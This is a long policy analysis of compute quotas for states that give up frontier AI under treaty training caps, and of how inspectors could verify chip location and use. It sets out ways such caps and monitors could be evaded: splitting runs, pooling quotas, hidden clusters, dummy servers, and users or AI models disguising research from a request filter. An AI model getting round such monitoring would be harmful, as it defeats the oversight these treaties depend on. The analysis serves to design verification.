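Chips are easy to count, but they differ so much in performance that a quota set as a number of chips doesn't fix how much computing power a state gets. Nvidia's H20, a weakened chip made for the Chinese market, equals about 0.15 H100s according to Epoch AI's data, and Google's TPUv7 equals about 2.3 according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. A promise of 10,000 "advanced AI chips" could therefore mean anything from 1,500 to 23,000 H100-equivalents. If the supplier replaces old chips one for one as hardware improves, the state also gains compute without negotiating for it.

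H100-equivalents correct for speed, so the supplier can meet the same obligation each year with fewer, newer chips and keep the gains from better hardware. However, they count only arithmetic. Li (2026), also of Epoch AI, has developed an index of inference performance that includes memory and the links between chips. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity for running agents grew much faster than its 8-bit computing speed, which rose 2.6-fold. If a quota is meant for inference, such an index would better measure what the state wants, though the parties would have to agree on the test and update it for new models.

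A quota set in FLOP per year measures the work done instead of the equipment. A fixed quota does not grow as chips improve, and it is easy to compare with a limit on the size of training runs. But like an allowance of chip-hours, it needs a maximum rate to prevent bursts of use and a minimum rate to keep daily services running.

A quota in megawatts is convenient for grid planners and for inspectors who estimate a site's capacity from satellite images, but the computing power it provides grows as chips use electricity more efficiently. Epoch AI converts the 0.6 gigawatts of OpenAI's data centers at the end of 2024 to about 400,000 H100-equivalents, and their 1.9 gigawatts a year later to 1.7 million. A 10-megawatt quota filled with OpenAI's mix of chips at each date would have grown from about 6,700 H100-equivalents to 8,900.

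A quota set in megawatts would give a state less computing power if its chips were less efficient. Europe 2031 puts China's share of world AI compute at 11.5 percent in gigawatts but only about 5 percent in H100-equivalents. An agreement would also have to specify whether the megawatts cover the whole data center or only the chips, since a whole data center draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, according to Epoch AI.

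A sum of money should buy more compute over time, because AI chips have historically become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year. Shortages can cancel that gain. Epoch AI reports that the price of an hour on a GPU rose by about 30 percent in the early months of 2026. Suppliers also pay very different prices for equivalent compute. In Epoch AI's data, an H100 costs about $25,000, while Google pays about $4,400 per H100-equivalent for an older custom chip, the TPU v6e. If the quota were worth $100 million, a supplier could meet it with Google's chips that had cost less than $18 million by valuing them at the H100 price.

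A quota set as a percentage of the world's stock of computing power protects the state's relative position, but it commits the supplier to an amount that nobody can know in advance and requires someone to measure the stock. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were running. One percent could mean anything from 120,000 to 200,000 H100-equivalents. The parties could avoid a yearly argument by agreeing in advance to use one organization's estimate, much as employers and unions agree on a price index for wage adjustments.

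### How fast does a fixed quota shrink?

The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025. Li's more recent figure puts its growth at 2.6-fold a year. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not yet statistically significant.

Suppose a state had received 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, 0.5 percent of all those sold by then. If the total grew 2.6-fold each year, it would reach 52 million by the end of 2026, and the state's share would fall to 0.19 percent. The share would halve about every nine months and be below 0.03 percent by the end of 2028.

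Growth may not stay so fast. Europe 2031 projects that bottlenecks in chipmaking will slow it, with total AI power capacity rising from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to around 370 by 2031. That is still a twelvefold increase, so a quota fixed in H100-equivalents would shrink by more than nine-tenths relative to total capacity, even if chips became no more efficient.

Even with a smaller share, a state could do more with the same quota each year as methods improved, provided the supplier replaced broken chips. CNAS cites an estimate that the compute needed to train a model of given ability halves every eight months. If that continued for three years, the same quota would go about 23 times as far in training. A fixed amount could satisfy a hospital that only wants to read its scans, but probably not a country whose companies compete with foreign firms using hundreds of times as much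 compute.

### Rules for adjusting the amount

The next table shows how the same starting quota would change under four adjustment rules if the world stock grew 2.6-fold a year. Figures are in H100-equivalents.

| Rule | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 | Share of world stock, end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed amount | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 0.03% |
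| Fixed budget, 30 percent more compute per dollar each year | 100,000 | 130,000 | 169,000 | 220,000 | 0.06% |
| Share may fall by at most a fifth each year | 100,000 | 208,000 | 433,000 | 900,000 | 0.26% |
| Constant share | 100,000 | 260,000 | 676,000 | 1,758,000 | 0.50% |

The supplier's costs fall every year if the quota is a fixed amount of compute, but rise steeply if it is a constant share. Even if each dollar bought 30 percent more compute every year, the chips in a constant-share quota would cost about eight times as much in 2028 as in the original quota. A supplier that promised a constant share in a year of slow growth might regret it when growth picked up.

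The rule in the third row adapts the "dilution limits" that the IMF has discussed to reassure members whose shares might shrink when quotas change. The state accepts some decline but knows the worst case in advance. The supplier must still provide nine times the original amount after three years, so a poorer supplier might insist on a larger permitted decline.

An agreement could also tie quotas to demand, but supply would soon fall far behind. Epoch AI finds that demand for tokens from models of a given size and price is growing roughly tenfold each year, while the capacity to produce them grows 3.4-fold. At these rates, such a quota would have to produce about 1,000 times as many tokens after three years, while the world could produce only about 39 times as many. States with smaller, more efficient models would need less computing power, but negotiators could hardly promise in advance how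 much less.

How often the parties review the quotas may matter as much as the rule for setting them. The IMF reviews its quotas at least every five years, which is reasonable for shares of GDP that move slowly. If compute kept growing 2.6-fold a year, the world stock would multiply by nearly 120 between reviews. The parties could adjust quotas each year by a published index, without reopening the whole bargain, and renegotiate fully perhaps every three years.

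A state that forgoes frontier development would also want its quota to have an absolute minimum. If a war or a financial crash shrank the world's stock of compute, a quota set as a constant share would shrink too, just when the country might find it hardest to buy compute elsewhere. The supplier would want an upper limit on automatic increases, because any increase has to stay below whatever ceiling the treaty sets and a larger quota gives its holder more capacity to break the agreement.

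## How do guaranteed quotas fit under a limit on AI training?

A quota can conflict with a compute cap, depending on whether the cap applies to a country, a site or a single training run. Delivering a quota of 10,000 H100-equivalents would break a national limit of 8,000. If the limit is 5,000 per site, the supplier can comply by dividing the quota between two sites. A limit on the size of a single training run would not prevent the supplier from delivering a quota of any size.

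The best-known draft treaties limit training runs, so negotiators could add large quotas to them without an obvious contradiction. The draft by Scher and colleagues at MIRI has no national limit, but it allows a limit on world chip production, which might have a similar effect. If a hundred states each had a quota of 100,000 H100-equivalents, the quotas would total 10 million, about half of the H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. If factories made little more than replacements, suppliers would have to take most of these chips from their current owners.

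### The ban on large training runs

The idea of a worldwide limit dates back to at least *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023), which recommended banning the development of AI systems with more than 10^24 FLOP of training compute, except at a single multinational research institution. Miotti then drafted *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). Its parties would prohibit systems above 10^24 FLOP, regulate those above 10^21, and meet at least once a year to review the limits. Miotti expected the limits to fall as better methods made smaller training runs more dangerous.

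Miotti's treaty commits its parties to cooperate on sharing AI's benefits but does not guarantee them compute. A quota added to the treaty would be less useful than its size suggests, because the treaty bans possessing and using systems above the training limit as well as developing them. For example, a hospital could not legally run the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-V3, even on guaranteed chips, because the model took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which is above the limit.

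Scher and colleagues also set their ban at 10^24 FLOP, but they would let people keep using models trained before the agreement. By their count, 50 to 100 models had passed the limit by mid-2025. For a state that wants its quota mainly for inference, access to these models could matter as much as the number of chips.

Before a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the state would have to submit its training code, its data and an estimate of the FLOP, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the facility. The run could use only techniques on an approved list. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no approval. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP would apply to further training of older models. Nobody can recall models that developers have already published, but inspectors can still prevent large modifications to them.

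MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains these numbers. Ideally, a treaty would limit what AI systems can do, but developers learn what a system can do only after training it, when it may be too late. Nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence. MIRI therefore set the limit a little below the training compute of 2025's near-frontier models, which it did not consider dangerous. The margin allows for better training methods in the one or two years before an agreement might take effect. MIRI acknowledges that FLOP is only a rough guide to capability, especially when developers use it for later training or inference.

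Scher and colleagues count the total number of operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. An 8-bit operation therefore counts as a full operation, so a state cannot double its allowance by switching to 8-bit arithmetic. Miotti's treaty defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, so the two limits of 10^24 are not quite the same.

### When does a site need monitoring?

The MIRI draft allows large facilities, but any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents must be in a declared facility under international monitoring. A supplier could therefore deliver 10,000 chips to one building if inspectors could monitor them.

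At 50 percent utilization and 16-bit precision, 16 H100s perform about 7.9 × 10^15 FLOP per second. They would need 15 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and about four years to reach 10^24. At 8-bit precision, they run twice as fast, which cuts these times to 7.3 days and about two years. An unmonitored site could therefore carry out a run that required approval, but would struggle to complete a banned one. Scher and colleagues add that few individuals own 16 of these chips, and that smaller clusters would be harder to find. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the version of the treaty on the book's website, notes that 16 is twice the number the book calls clearly safe.

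This rule affects how a state can use its quota. Suppose a government wants to put 16 chips in each of 625 hospitals so that patients' scans never leave the building. No hospital would exceed the limit, and the country would have 10,000 unmonitored chips. The draft forbids the state from networking these chips for prohibited training or spreading chips across too many sites to monitor, but secret networking would be hard to rule out.

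In April 2026, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* tightened the rule after simulations of training across many small sites connected by the internet. Monitoring would also apply to any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the total in 16 H100s. MIRI estimates that this would nearly double the cost of a secret distributed run and require five times as many sites. But a hospital needs memory to run large models on long medical records, so the change would also reduce how much useful inference it could do without monitoring. A state that forgoes frontier development would probably have to keep most of its quota in large declared data centers.

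### How many runs fit into a quota?

At 40 percent utilization, 10,000 H100-equivalents perform 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. That is enough for about 126 training runs of 10^24 FLOP, each taking 2.9 days. The same chips could instead complete about 12,600 runs of just under 10^22 FLOP a year, one every 42 minutes, and none would need approval.

This annual total is more than Anthropic used to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026. Each of those models took less than 10^26 FLOP, according to Anthropic's Sam McCandlish, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The limit on training runs, rather than the size of the quota, would stop the state from legally training such a model.

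A hundred small models trained separately are not equivalent to one model trained with a hundred times the compute, but developers can make small runs add up to a larger one by starting each from the parameters that the last one produced. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) warns of a similar problem with chips that halt when a job reaches a set number of FLOP, because a developer could divide a large job into smaller ones that each stay under the limit.

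The treaty therefore has to specify which computation counts toward which model. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), Aguirre would add the compute used for later training, and for preparing its data, to the compute that produced the original model. If a smaller model learns from a larger one's output, its total would include the larger model's training. Under this rule, ten successive runs of 10^24 FLOP on the same model would count as 10^25 FLOP. Scher and colleagues set their limits per run, so a state might argue that ten rounds of further training on an old model were ten lawful runs. Inspectors could still refuse to approve any round above 10^22 FLOP.

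Aguirre would not count trial models that people decide to discard. This is reasonable if the aim is to measure the finished model, but it would let a state use most of its quota for trials. The state could discard 125 models, keep one, and report a single run of 10^24 FLOP. Its researchers would still have learned from the discarded models which methods work.

A separate annual budget for training would limit such experiments. A state with 10,000 H100-equivalents that could use 10 percent of its compute for training could do about 12 runs of 10^24 FLOP a year, or a larger number of small ones, and discarded trials would count toward the budget. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* describes licenses that give chips a fixed allowance of FLOP. These could enforce a limit on total compute, but enforcing a training budget also requires a way to distinguish training from inference.

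### Would an inference-only quota solve the problem?

The simplest rule would let the state run finished models but forbid it to train any. Its hospitals and ministries could use almost the entire quota, and the supplier would not be supporting a rival AI program. However, developers also run finished models to make new ones.

Reinforcement learning is one example. A model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model's parameters to make successful ones more likely. Producing the attempts is inference. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), which proposes how AI companies could report their compute use, classifies the attempts as "internal inference".

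In reinforcement learning, generating a model's attempts at problems can take much more computation than the training itself. Training on a token takes about six operations per parameter, compared with two for producing it. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts of equal length at each problem, and its developer trains it on only one. Inference then takes 32 operations for every six of training, or 84 percent of the total. If only the training counted toward a treaty's limit, a run recorded as 10^24 FLOP would have used more than 6 × 10^24. Scher and colleagues include reinforcement learning in their definition of a training run, but a treaty should state explicitly that the attempts count too.

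A state could also use inference to generate training data for someone else's model. A tenth of a 10,000-chip quota, running a model with 100 billion active parameters at 20 percent utilization, could process about 86 billion tokens a day. A training run of 10^24 FLOP on a model with 32 billion parameters uses around 5 trillion tokens, which those chips could produce in two months at that rate. It would take longer in practice, because chips usually generate text less efficiently than they process input.

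If the MIRI draft bound every country, the data would be less of a concern, since no one could legally use it for a training run above 10^24 FLOP. But if supplier states kept their frontier programs, a forgoing state could contribute to frontier AI without doing any training itself, by selling data to a frontier company.

AI agents present a harder problem because they can do AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* observes that developers increasingly use AI systems to build the next versions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimates that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR, an independent evaluator, attributes most of the increase to AI's help with research, although Anthropic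 redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Research agents might need only a small part of a quota. One percent of a 10,000-chip quota, or 100 H100-equivalents, could serve roughly 400 to 1,600 heavy users, assuming the rate of use Epoch AI reports for Meta's employees and the 100-billion-parameter model from the earlier estimate of national demand. Scher and colleagues think the people critical to frontier development probably number in the hundreds. The agents might not be as good as those people, and they would need more chips to test their ideas, but one percent of the quota could still support a sizable research program.

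Scher and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. In August 2025, they judged that it was not obvious that existing models could do much to advance superintelligence through inference alone. They warned that if AI became able to automate much of its own development, an agreement would also have to control inference, using more invasive measures. METR's findings make it harder to rely on the 2025 judgment.

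### What would a permitted-use list have to say?

A state and its supplier could replace the word "inference" with a list of permitted uses. The MIRI draft's list of approved training techniques is a partial template, and the draft allows exceptions for work such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. A list for a quota would have to cover the purpose of each use and what happens to its output. The following rules, which use MIRI's thresholds, are one possibility.

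| Use of the quota | Possible rule |
|---|---|
| Running an approved model for hospitals, ministries, companies or the public | No limit within the quota |
| Weather simulations and other computing without AI | No limit within the quota |
| Adapting an approved model to a local language or to medical records | Up to 10^23 FLOP per model in total, with approval above 10^22 |
| Training a specialized model, such as one that reads scans | Up to 10^24 FLOP, with approval above 10^22; more only by special exception |
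| Producing attempts for reinforcement learning | Counts toward the run that uses them |
| Writing data to train a general-purpose model | Needs approval and counts toward that model's limit |
| Using agents to invent or test ways of training general-purpose models | Forbidden, even in small amounts |

The list would also have to include the approved models and a procedure for states to add new ones. Otherwise, a supplier could deliver all the promised chips but refuse permission to run any useful model on them.

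Computing used for inference can later become part of training. A ministry might run a chatbot for its citizens and decide a year later to train a model on the conversations. Dean and Larsen would have companies record whether each batch of inference feeds into training. In their example company, 2 percent of compute goes to customer conversations that the developer later uses for training. A treaty could require the state to ask permission before reusing such data, and could count the original inference toward the new model's training compute.

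Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, propose tests for a classification of AI companies' work. Under these tests, restricting the listed activities should substantially slow AI progress even if companies relabel their work, and experts should mostly agree on how to classify that work. Westover and Sheffield would rather restrict some harmless work than miss work that advances AI.

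That preference would hurt a forgoing state more than a company slowing its own research. Each harmless use on the forbidden list takes away part of what the state received for its restraint. The agreement could reduce this loss by letting the state use those chip-hours for something else. Westover and Sheffield also treat activities that use little computation as negligible. That is riskier for research agents, since even one percent of a quota could support hundreds of them.

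Someone will have to decide whether to allow uses that nobody foresaw, and a delay can be as damaging as a refusal. In the treaty on the book's website, a medium-sized training run would count as approved if an international agency did not respond within 30 days, though the agency could extend its review. The later version by Scher and colleagues requires written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, and either side could withhold it. A state whose quota depended on such approvals would want a deadline for decisions and a right to appeal them.

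### What happens when the limit changes?

A new limit on training runs changes what the holder of a quota can do with it, but not the size of the quota. The table assumes 40 percent utilization and compares a state that has 10,000 H100-equivalents with a supplier that has a million.

| Largest permitted run | Runs a year on 10,000 chips | Time per run on 10,000 chips | Time per run on 1 million chips |
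|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 1,262 | 7 hours | 4 minutes |
| 10^24 FLOP | 126 | 2.9 days | 42 minutes |
| 10^25 FLOP | 12.6 | 29 days | 7 hours |
| 10^26 FLOP | 1.3 | 289 days | 2.9 days |

If the parties raised the limit from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP, the supplier could use the higher limit within the week. The forgoing state would need most of its annual quota for one run at that limit. The forgoing state might therefore oppose the increase unless its quota grew or it received access to the new models.

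Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects an agreement to raise its limit in steps as the parties meet agreed conditions. One possible condition is that experts agree development has become safer. If the forgoing state may also train up to the new limit, the supplier could argue that the state is no longer giving up enough to deserve a quota. The original bargain would have to specify whether the state's limit rises with everyone else's and, if so, whether the state keeps its quota.

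Better algorithms will create pressure to lower the limit. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended that the United States regulate large developers' models from 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^26, IT之家 reports. McCandlish argues that regulators should also consider what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research. The number of applications for approval creates pressure to raise the limit. Epoch AI finds that a fixed threshold covers more and more models, so regulators must either handle many models or raise the threshold. Under MIRI's rules, one state with 10,000 H100-equivalents could ask inspectors to approve more than three runs of 10^23 FLOP every day.

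The head of MIRI's proposed technical body could change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. A state halfway through a lawful medical training run might have to stop, and would want its lost chip-hours back. Scher and colleagues also suggest that the limit for unmonitored sites might have to fall from 16 H100-equivalents to eight. Hospitals with 16 chips would then have to accept monitoring, give up half of them, or move the work to a declared data center.

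A treaty could also replace FLOP with another measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that reinforcement learning does not affect this measure. If a treaty limited only pretraining loss, a state could use its whole quota for reinforcement learning on an existing model without getting closer to the limit.

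### Can states trade or pool their quotas?

Trading works well for pollution permits because a ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage whichever factory emits it. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes a similar system for AI, giving companies tradable allowances under an annual cap on inference. The cap is meant to make AI more efficient, and it excludes training because a general limit might harm research. This would poorly suit a state that gives up frontier development, because such a state wants compute mainly for inference.

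The amount of compute one developer controls matters for training. A buyer that combined ten states' quotas, as in the earlier shared data center example, would still be bound by the limit on each run. But it could use the purchased chips for 1,260 runs of 10^24 FLOP a year, unless they counted toward a national limit.

Selling services would be safer than selling control of the chips. For example, a state with spare capacity could run an approved model for its neighbors' hospitals and charge for the answers. The buyers could not train models on the chips, but they might collect the answers as training data, so the rules on data would have to apply to them too.

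Ten states that want to train a medical model together might each claim an allowance of 10^24 FLOP and pool them for a joint run of 10^25 FLOP. To prevent this, the treaty should apply the limit to the model's total training compute, regardless of how many states contribute or where their chips are. The partners could still share the cost of a run within the limit, or ask for a medical exception and accept closer supervision.

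## How could inspectors tell what a quota is used for?

A cap on training or a list of permitted uses restrains a state only if someone can check compliance. Inspectors would have to establish both where the quota's chips are and what they compute. Counting 10,000 chips in a declared building would not tell them whether the chips are being used to analyze hospital scans or to train a forbidden model. Even a perfect record of what those chips did would not cover chips in a building the state never declared.

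### Where are the chips?

Governments could start counting chips with existing methods. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe a routine they think states could set up in less than a year. Each state declares its AI data centers, and a central registry records every chip's owner and location. Inspectors visit, compare a random sample of chips with the registry, and install their own cameras to check that nobody removes or swaps chips between visits. They can also monitor everything that passes through the gates, as inspectors did under the START nuclear arms treaty.

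A quota makes missing chips easier to detect, because the supplier knows the serial number of every chip it delivered. Inspectors don't have to check them all. If 500 of 10,000 chips are missing, a random sample of 60 serial numbers has a 95 percent chance of including at least one missing chip. If only 16 are missing, the size of the largest cluster that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored, inspectors would have to check about 1,700 to have the same chance.

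Inspectors who count chips can be deceived if they trust the labels. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a 2026 American indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro, who allegedly showed inspectors dummy servers in place of machines that had already gone to China. The paper recommends that inspectors test whether the equipment works. It also suggests choosing serial numbers at random and requiring the owner to send those chips to a nearby embassy within 24 to 48 hours, which no regulator does yet. At the failure rate the paper cites, a data center with 10,000 chips already replaces about 45 a year. Sending 60 for inspection would more than double the disruption, but those 60 would be less than 1 percent of the quota.

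Chips could also help prove their location. A trusted server sends a message to a chip, the chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometers away. Engineers have built a rudimentary version for the H100, and Nvidia is developing one that will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chips' software would cost less than $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location checks on exported AI chips, passed a committee of the US House of Representatives in March 2026.

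This check could show that a chip had left the country, but probably not that someone had moved it across town. It works only while the chip is running and connected to a network. It also depends on the chip's key staying secret, since anyone who extracted the key could make another machine answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips protect their keys well enough against the most capable governments.

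Undeclared chips are harder to monitor than declared ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements and concludes that if violations come to require less compute, monitoring known sites will remain feasible but finding hidden ones will not. Satellites reliably detect data centers above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, and may miss smaller ones. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner. A whole quota of 10,000 chips would be at the edge of what satellites can detect, so inspectors would do better to track the chips from the factory than to search for them later.

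### Why gather chips in declared facilities?

Of the eight proposals, only the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues would consolidate chips in monitored facilities, mainly because existing chips are not secure enough for inspectors to monitor remotely. People and cameras have to be near them, which is practical only in a limited number of buildings. Keeping one inspector on duty around the clock takes about five staff. With one post per building, a quota of 10,000 chips would need about five inspectors if the chips were all in one building and about 100 if they were spread across 20. Koopmanschap and Barten add that if every other safeguard failed, someone could cut the power to a consolidated site from a single point.

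A state could still own its chips and use them over a network, but it would have to disclose their locations, admit inspectors permanently, and report every chip it moved or replaced. Its army therefore could not keep a large cluster at a secret base.

### What are the chips computing?

Inspectors can confirm that a data center is off by checking its power supply, which may be enough for a treaty that halts AI development. In *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), David (in Somerville) expects that governments agreeing to a pause now would probably have to close data centers and use inspectors and satellites to check compliance, because better tools are not ready. David is not a specialist, but Scher and Thiergart likewise judged in 2024 that most methods needed years of research. A quota is worthless to a state that can't run the chips, so a quota depends more than a pause does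 on tools that can check chips while they run.

The simplest tool is a log of every job. Cloud companies already record chip-hours, chip types and power use for billing, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates these records as usable now. They don't cover machines that a state runs itself, so the state would write the log for those. For a training run, the log would also have to preserve the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model, so that someone could repeat the run.

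Inspectors could then subtract the logged work from what the chips could have done. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls this compute accounting. Ten thousand H100-equivalents supply 87.6 million chip-hours a year. At 40 percent utilization, a run of 10^24 FLOP, the MIRI draft's limit, takes about 690,000 chip-hours, or 0.8 percent of the total. To rule out one such run, inspectors would have to account for more than 99 percent of the year's chip-hours. Yet Scher and Thiergart note that a training run declared as 10^25 FLOP may have taken 1.5 × 10^25, because chips often repeat calculations to save memory. With gaps that large, accounting could rule out a huge secret run but not one just above MIRI's limit.

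To test whether the log is true, inspectors could have a separate data center, trusted by both sides, rerun randomly chosen parts of it. The data center would report only whether the results matched. Researchers have published methods for this, but Baker and colleagues list the trusted data center among the things that still need to be built. Rerunning a job confirms that it happened, but not that the chips did nothing else.

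The operator could also change the log later. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, have designed a device to prevent this. It sits on the cables that connect a data center to the outside world and turns all passing data into hashes, short codes that change if the data change. Inspectors receive only the hashes. The operator keeps the data, but inspectors can choose any part of it, which the operator must then submit to a secure facility. If the operator had misreported 0.1 percent of its records, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 percent chance of catching at least one false record. The device is only a design, but Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration version in a few months. The device would make sending the results of secret work out of the building harder, but would not stop the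 work itself.

Sensors on the power supply could detect work that is missing from the log. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used a probe to record 23.4 hours of electric current on one Nvidia H200 chip. A program learned the patterns of the declared work (inference and idling) and flagged anything else. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

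This prototype has monitored only one chip running a small model. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if 10,000 chips each had a false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would face about 27,000 a day. The method also needs an accurate recording of the permitted work. When the recording left out idling, the monitor signalled an alarm almost constantly while the chip idled. If the recording was corrupt, the monitor could miss hidden training and give no warning. A country whose hospitals, ministries and weather service all used the quota would need many recordings, and new ones whenever the work changed.

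Inspectors would need to know less about each job if the connections between chips were limited. Scher and Thiergart would divide a data center into pods of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each pod and slow links to everything else. If a pod could exchange only 20 megabytes a second with the outside, it could still handle about five million tokens of text each second. But if several pods trained a model with 32 billion parameters together, each would need nearly an hour to share about 64 gigabytes of updates at every step. Scher and Thiergart estimated that governments could introduce such limits within a year using existing network equipment, without seeing any code.

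However, a single pod of 128 H100-equivalents could reach 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the MIRI draft, in 226 days. It would take six years to reach 10^25 FLOP, so pods of that size would suit the higher limit better. The slow links would also hamper permitted work that moves a lot of data, such as video or large weather simulations. New methods of training across distant chips may weaken the protection.

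The strictest option is hardware that runs only approved jobs. Under one proposed design, a secure processor sits beside each AI chip in an enclosure that disables the chip if anyone tampers with it. An international authority would approve specific jobs, such as running a particular open-weight model on a particular server, and the processor would block all others. Ansari cites an estimate that controls on the chips themselves would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to become widespread. By then, the first chips in a quota would be due for replacement. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could fit separate processors to existing chips sooner.

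Such hardware could also require a license that expires unless the authority renews it. The authority could then shut down a country's hospital services by letting a license expire. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. A state would want each license to last long enough for it to find another supplier, but a long license would also give it more time to misuse the chips.

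### What can a state keep secret?

A supplier wants to know what its chips are used for, while the recipient has patient records, tax files and military plans to protect. Much of the research on verification is about protecting other kinds of information. Scher and Thiergart, for example, consider the United States and China checking each other, and worry mainly about exposing model weights and code. A state that forgoes frontier development and runs an approved open-weight model has few secrets of that kind. Its sensitive information is in the questions that officials and doctors ask the model and in the answers they get.

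Power sensors and connection limits suit a quota fairly well because they can help rule out large training runs without revealing what users ask the models. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could make AI agreements credible without exposing the secrets of states or companies. That is plausible for training, but harder for forbidden inference, such as using agents to invent new training methods, because it may look just like ordinary work from outside the chips. To detect it, inspectors would need some information about the content of the work.

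One compromise is to run an agreed filter inside the data center that checks every request and reports to inspectors only how many look suspicious. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that users or AI models might disguise their work from such a filter. The filter would also flag some harmless requests. If 50 million people each made three requests a day, flagging one harmless request in a thousand would produce 150,000 false alarms daily. Someone would have to read at least a sample of them, including some patients' questions.

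Another compromise is confidential computing, in which recent chips process data in a sealed area that the machine's operator cannot read. The state and the inspectors would both approve the checking program that runs there, and the inspectors would see only its result. But the UN Scientific Advisory Board doubts that the seal would hold against every government. The parties could instead let inspectors see the data and restrict what they can pass on. Scher and Thiergart suggest inspectors who live at the site and have limited communication with their own country.

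Defense ministries may reject all of these. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative observes that a scheme suitable for road traffic data may be impractical for state secrets. The agreement could exempt a few chips from inspection, as the MIRI draft does for clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents, but the safe number is small. A cluster of 500 H100-equivalents at 40 percent utilization could reach 10^24 FLOP in 58 days, so a military cluster of that size would need sensors on its power and cables even if nobody examined its code. The supplier might then be confident that the chips were not training a large model, but would not know whether they were helping to choose targets. If that mattered to the supplier, it would have to exclude military use from the quota and accept that it could not fully verify compliance.

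Interviews with staff and protection for whistleblowers could fill some of the gaps, and neither needs new technology. Baker and colleagues caution that the value of both methods depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. A secret military project would presumably choose loyal people and tell as few as possible.

### How much does the location of the quota matter?

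Chips on a state's own soil would need the most inspection. The state would control the building and write the log, so inspectors would have to bring their own cameras and sensors and could stay only as long as the government let them. In return, the state could keep its data in the country, except for any samples it sent to a trusted data center.

At a joint data center, one team of inspectors could serve every member, and the operator would keep the log instead of the state. Each state would have to protect its secrets from the other members as well as from the supplier. Giving each state its own block of chips would help, although pooling hours makes better use of the machines. Inspectors could fit sensors and connection limits to one state's block, whereas in a pool several countries' jobs would run on the same chips.

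With a hosted reserve, finding the chips is easy, because the host can count them and the owner cannot remove them without the host's help. Protecting the owner's secrets is harder. Its sensitive data would pass through a building in a foreign country, and it would be reluctant to admit inspectors who worked for the host or the supplier. The owner, host and supplier might all accept staff from a neutral agency. A state could also divide its quota, keeping a small part at home for defense, monitored by power sensors, and using the rest abroad for weather models and public chatbots, where detailed logs would reveal little that it wanted to hide.

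## How much capacity to break the agreement does a quota leave behind?

When inspectors report a violation, other governments need time to act before the violator finishes. Nuclear negotiators measure that time as breakout time, which is how long a country would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb after deciding to break its commitments. Before the 2015 nuclear deal, American officials put Iran's breakout time at two to three months, and the negotiators aimed to raise it to at least a year. The deal let Iran keep about a third of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, but required it to give up most of its enriched uranium.

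A compute quota raises a similar problem, because chips that serve hospitals can also train a forbidden model. For AI, breakout time runs from the decision to violate the agreement to the completion of a forbidden system:

breakout time = preparation time + required FLOP ÷ (number of chips × speed of each chip × utilization)

The table gives the computing part of this sum at 40 percent utilization, with no allowance for preparation.

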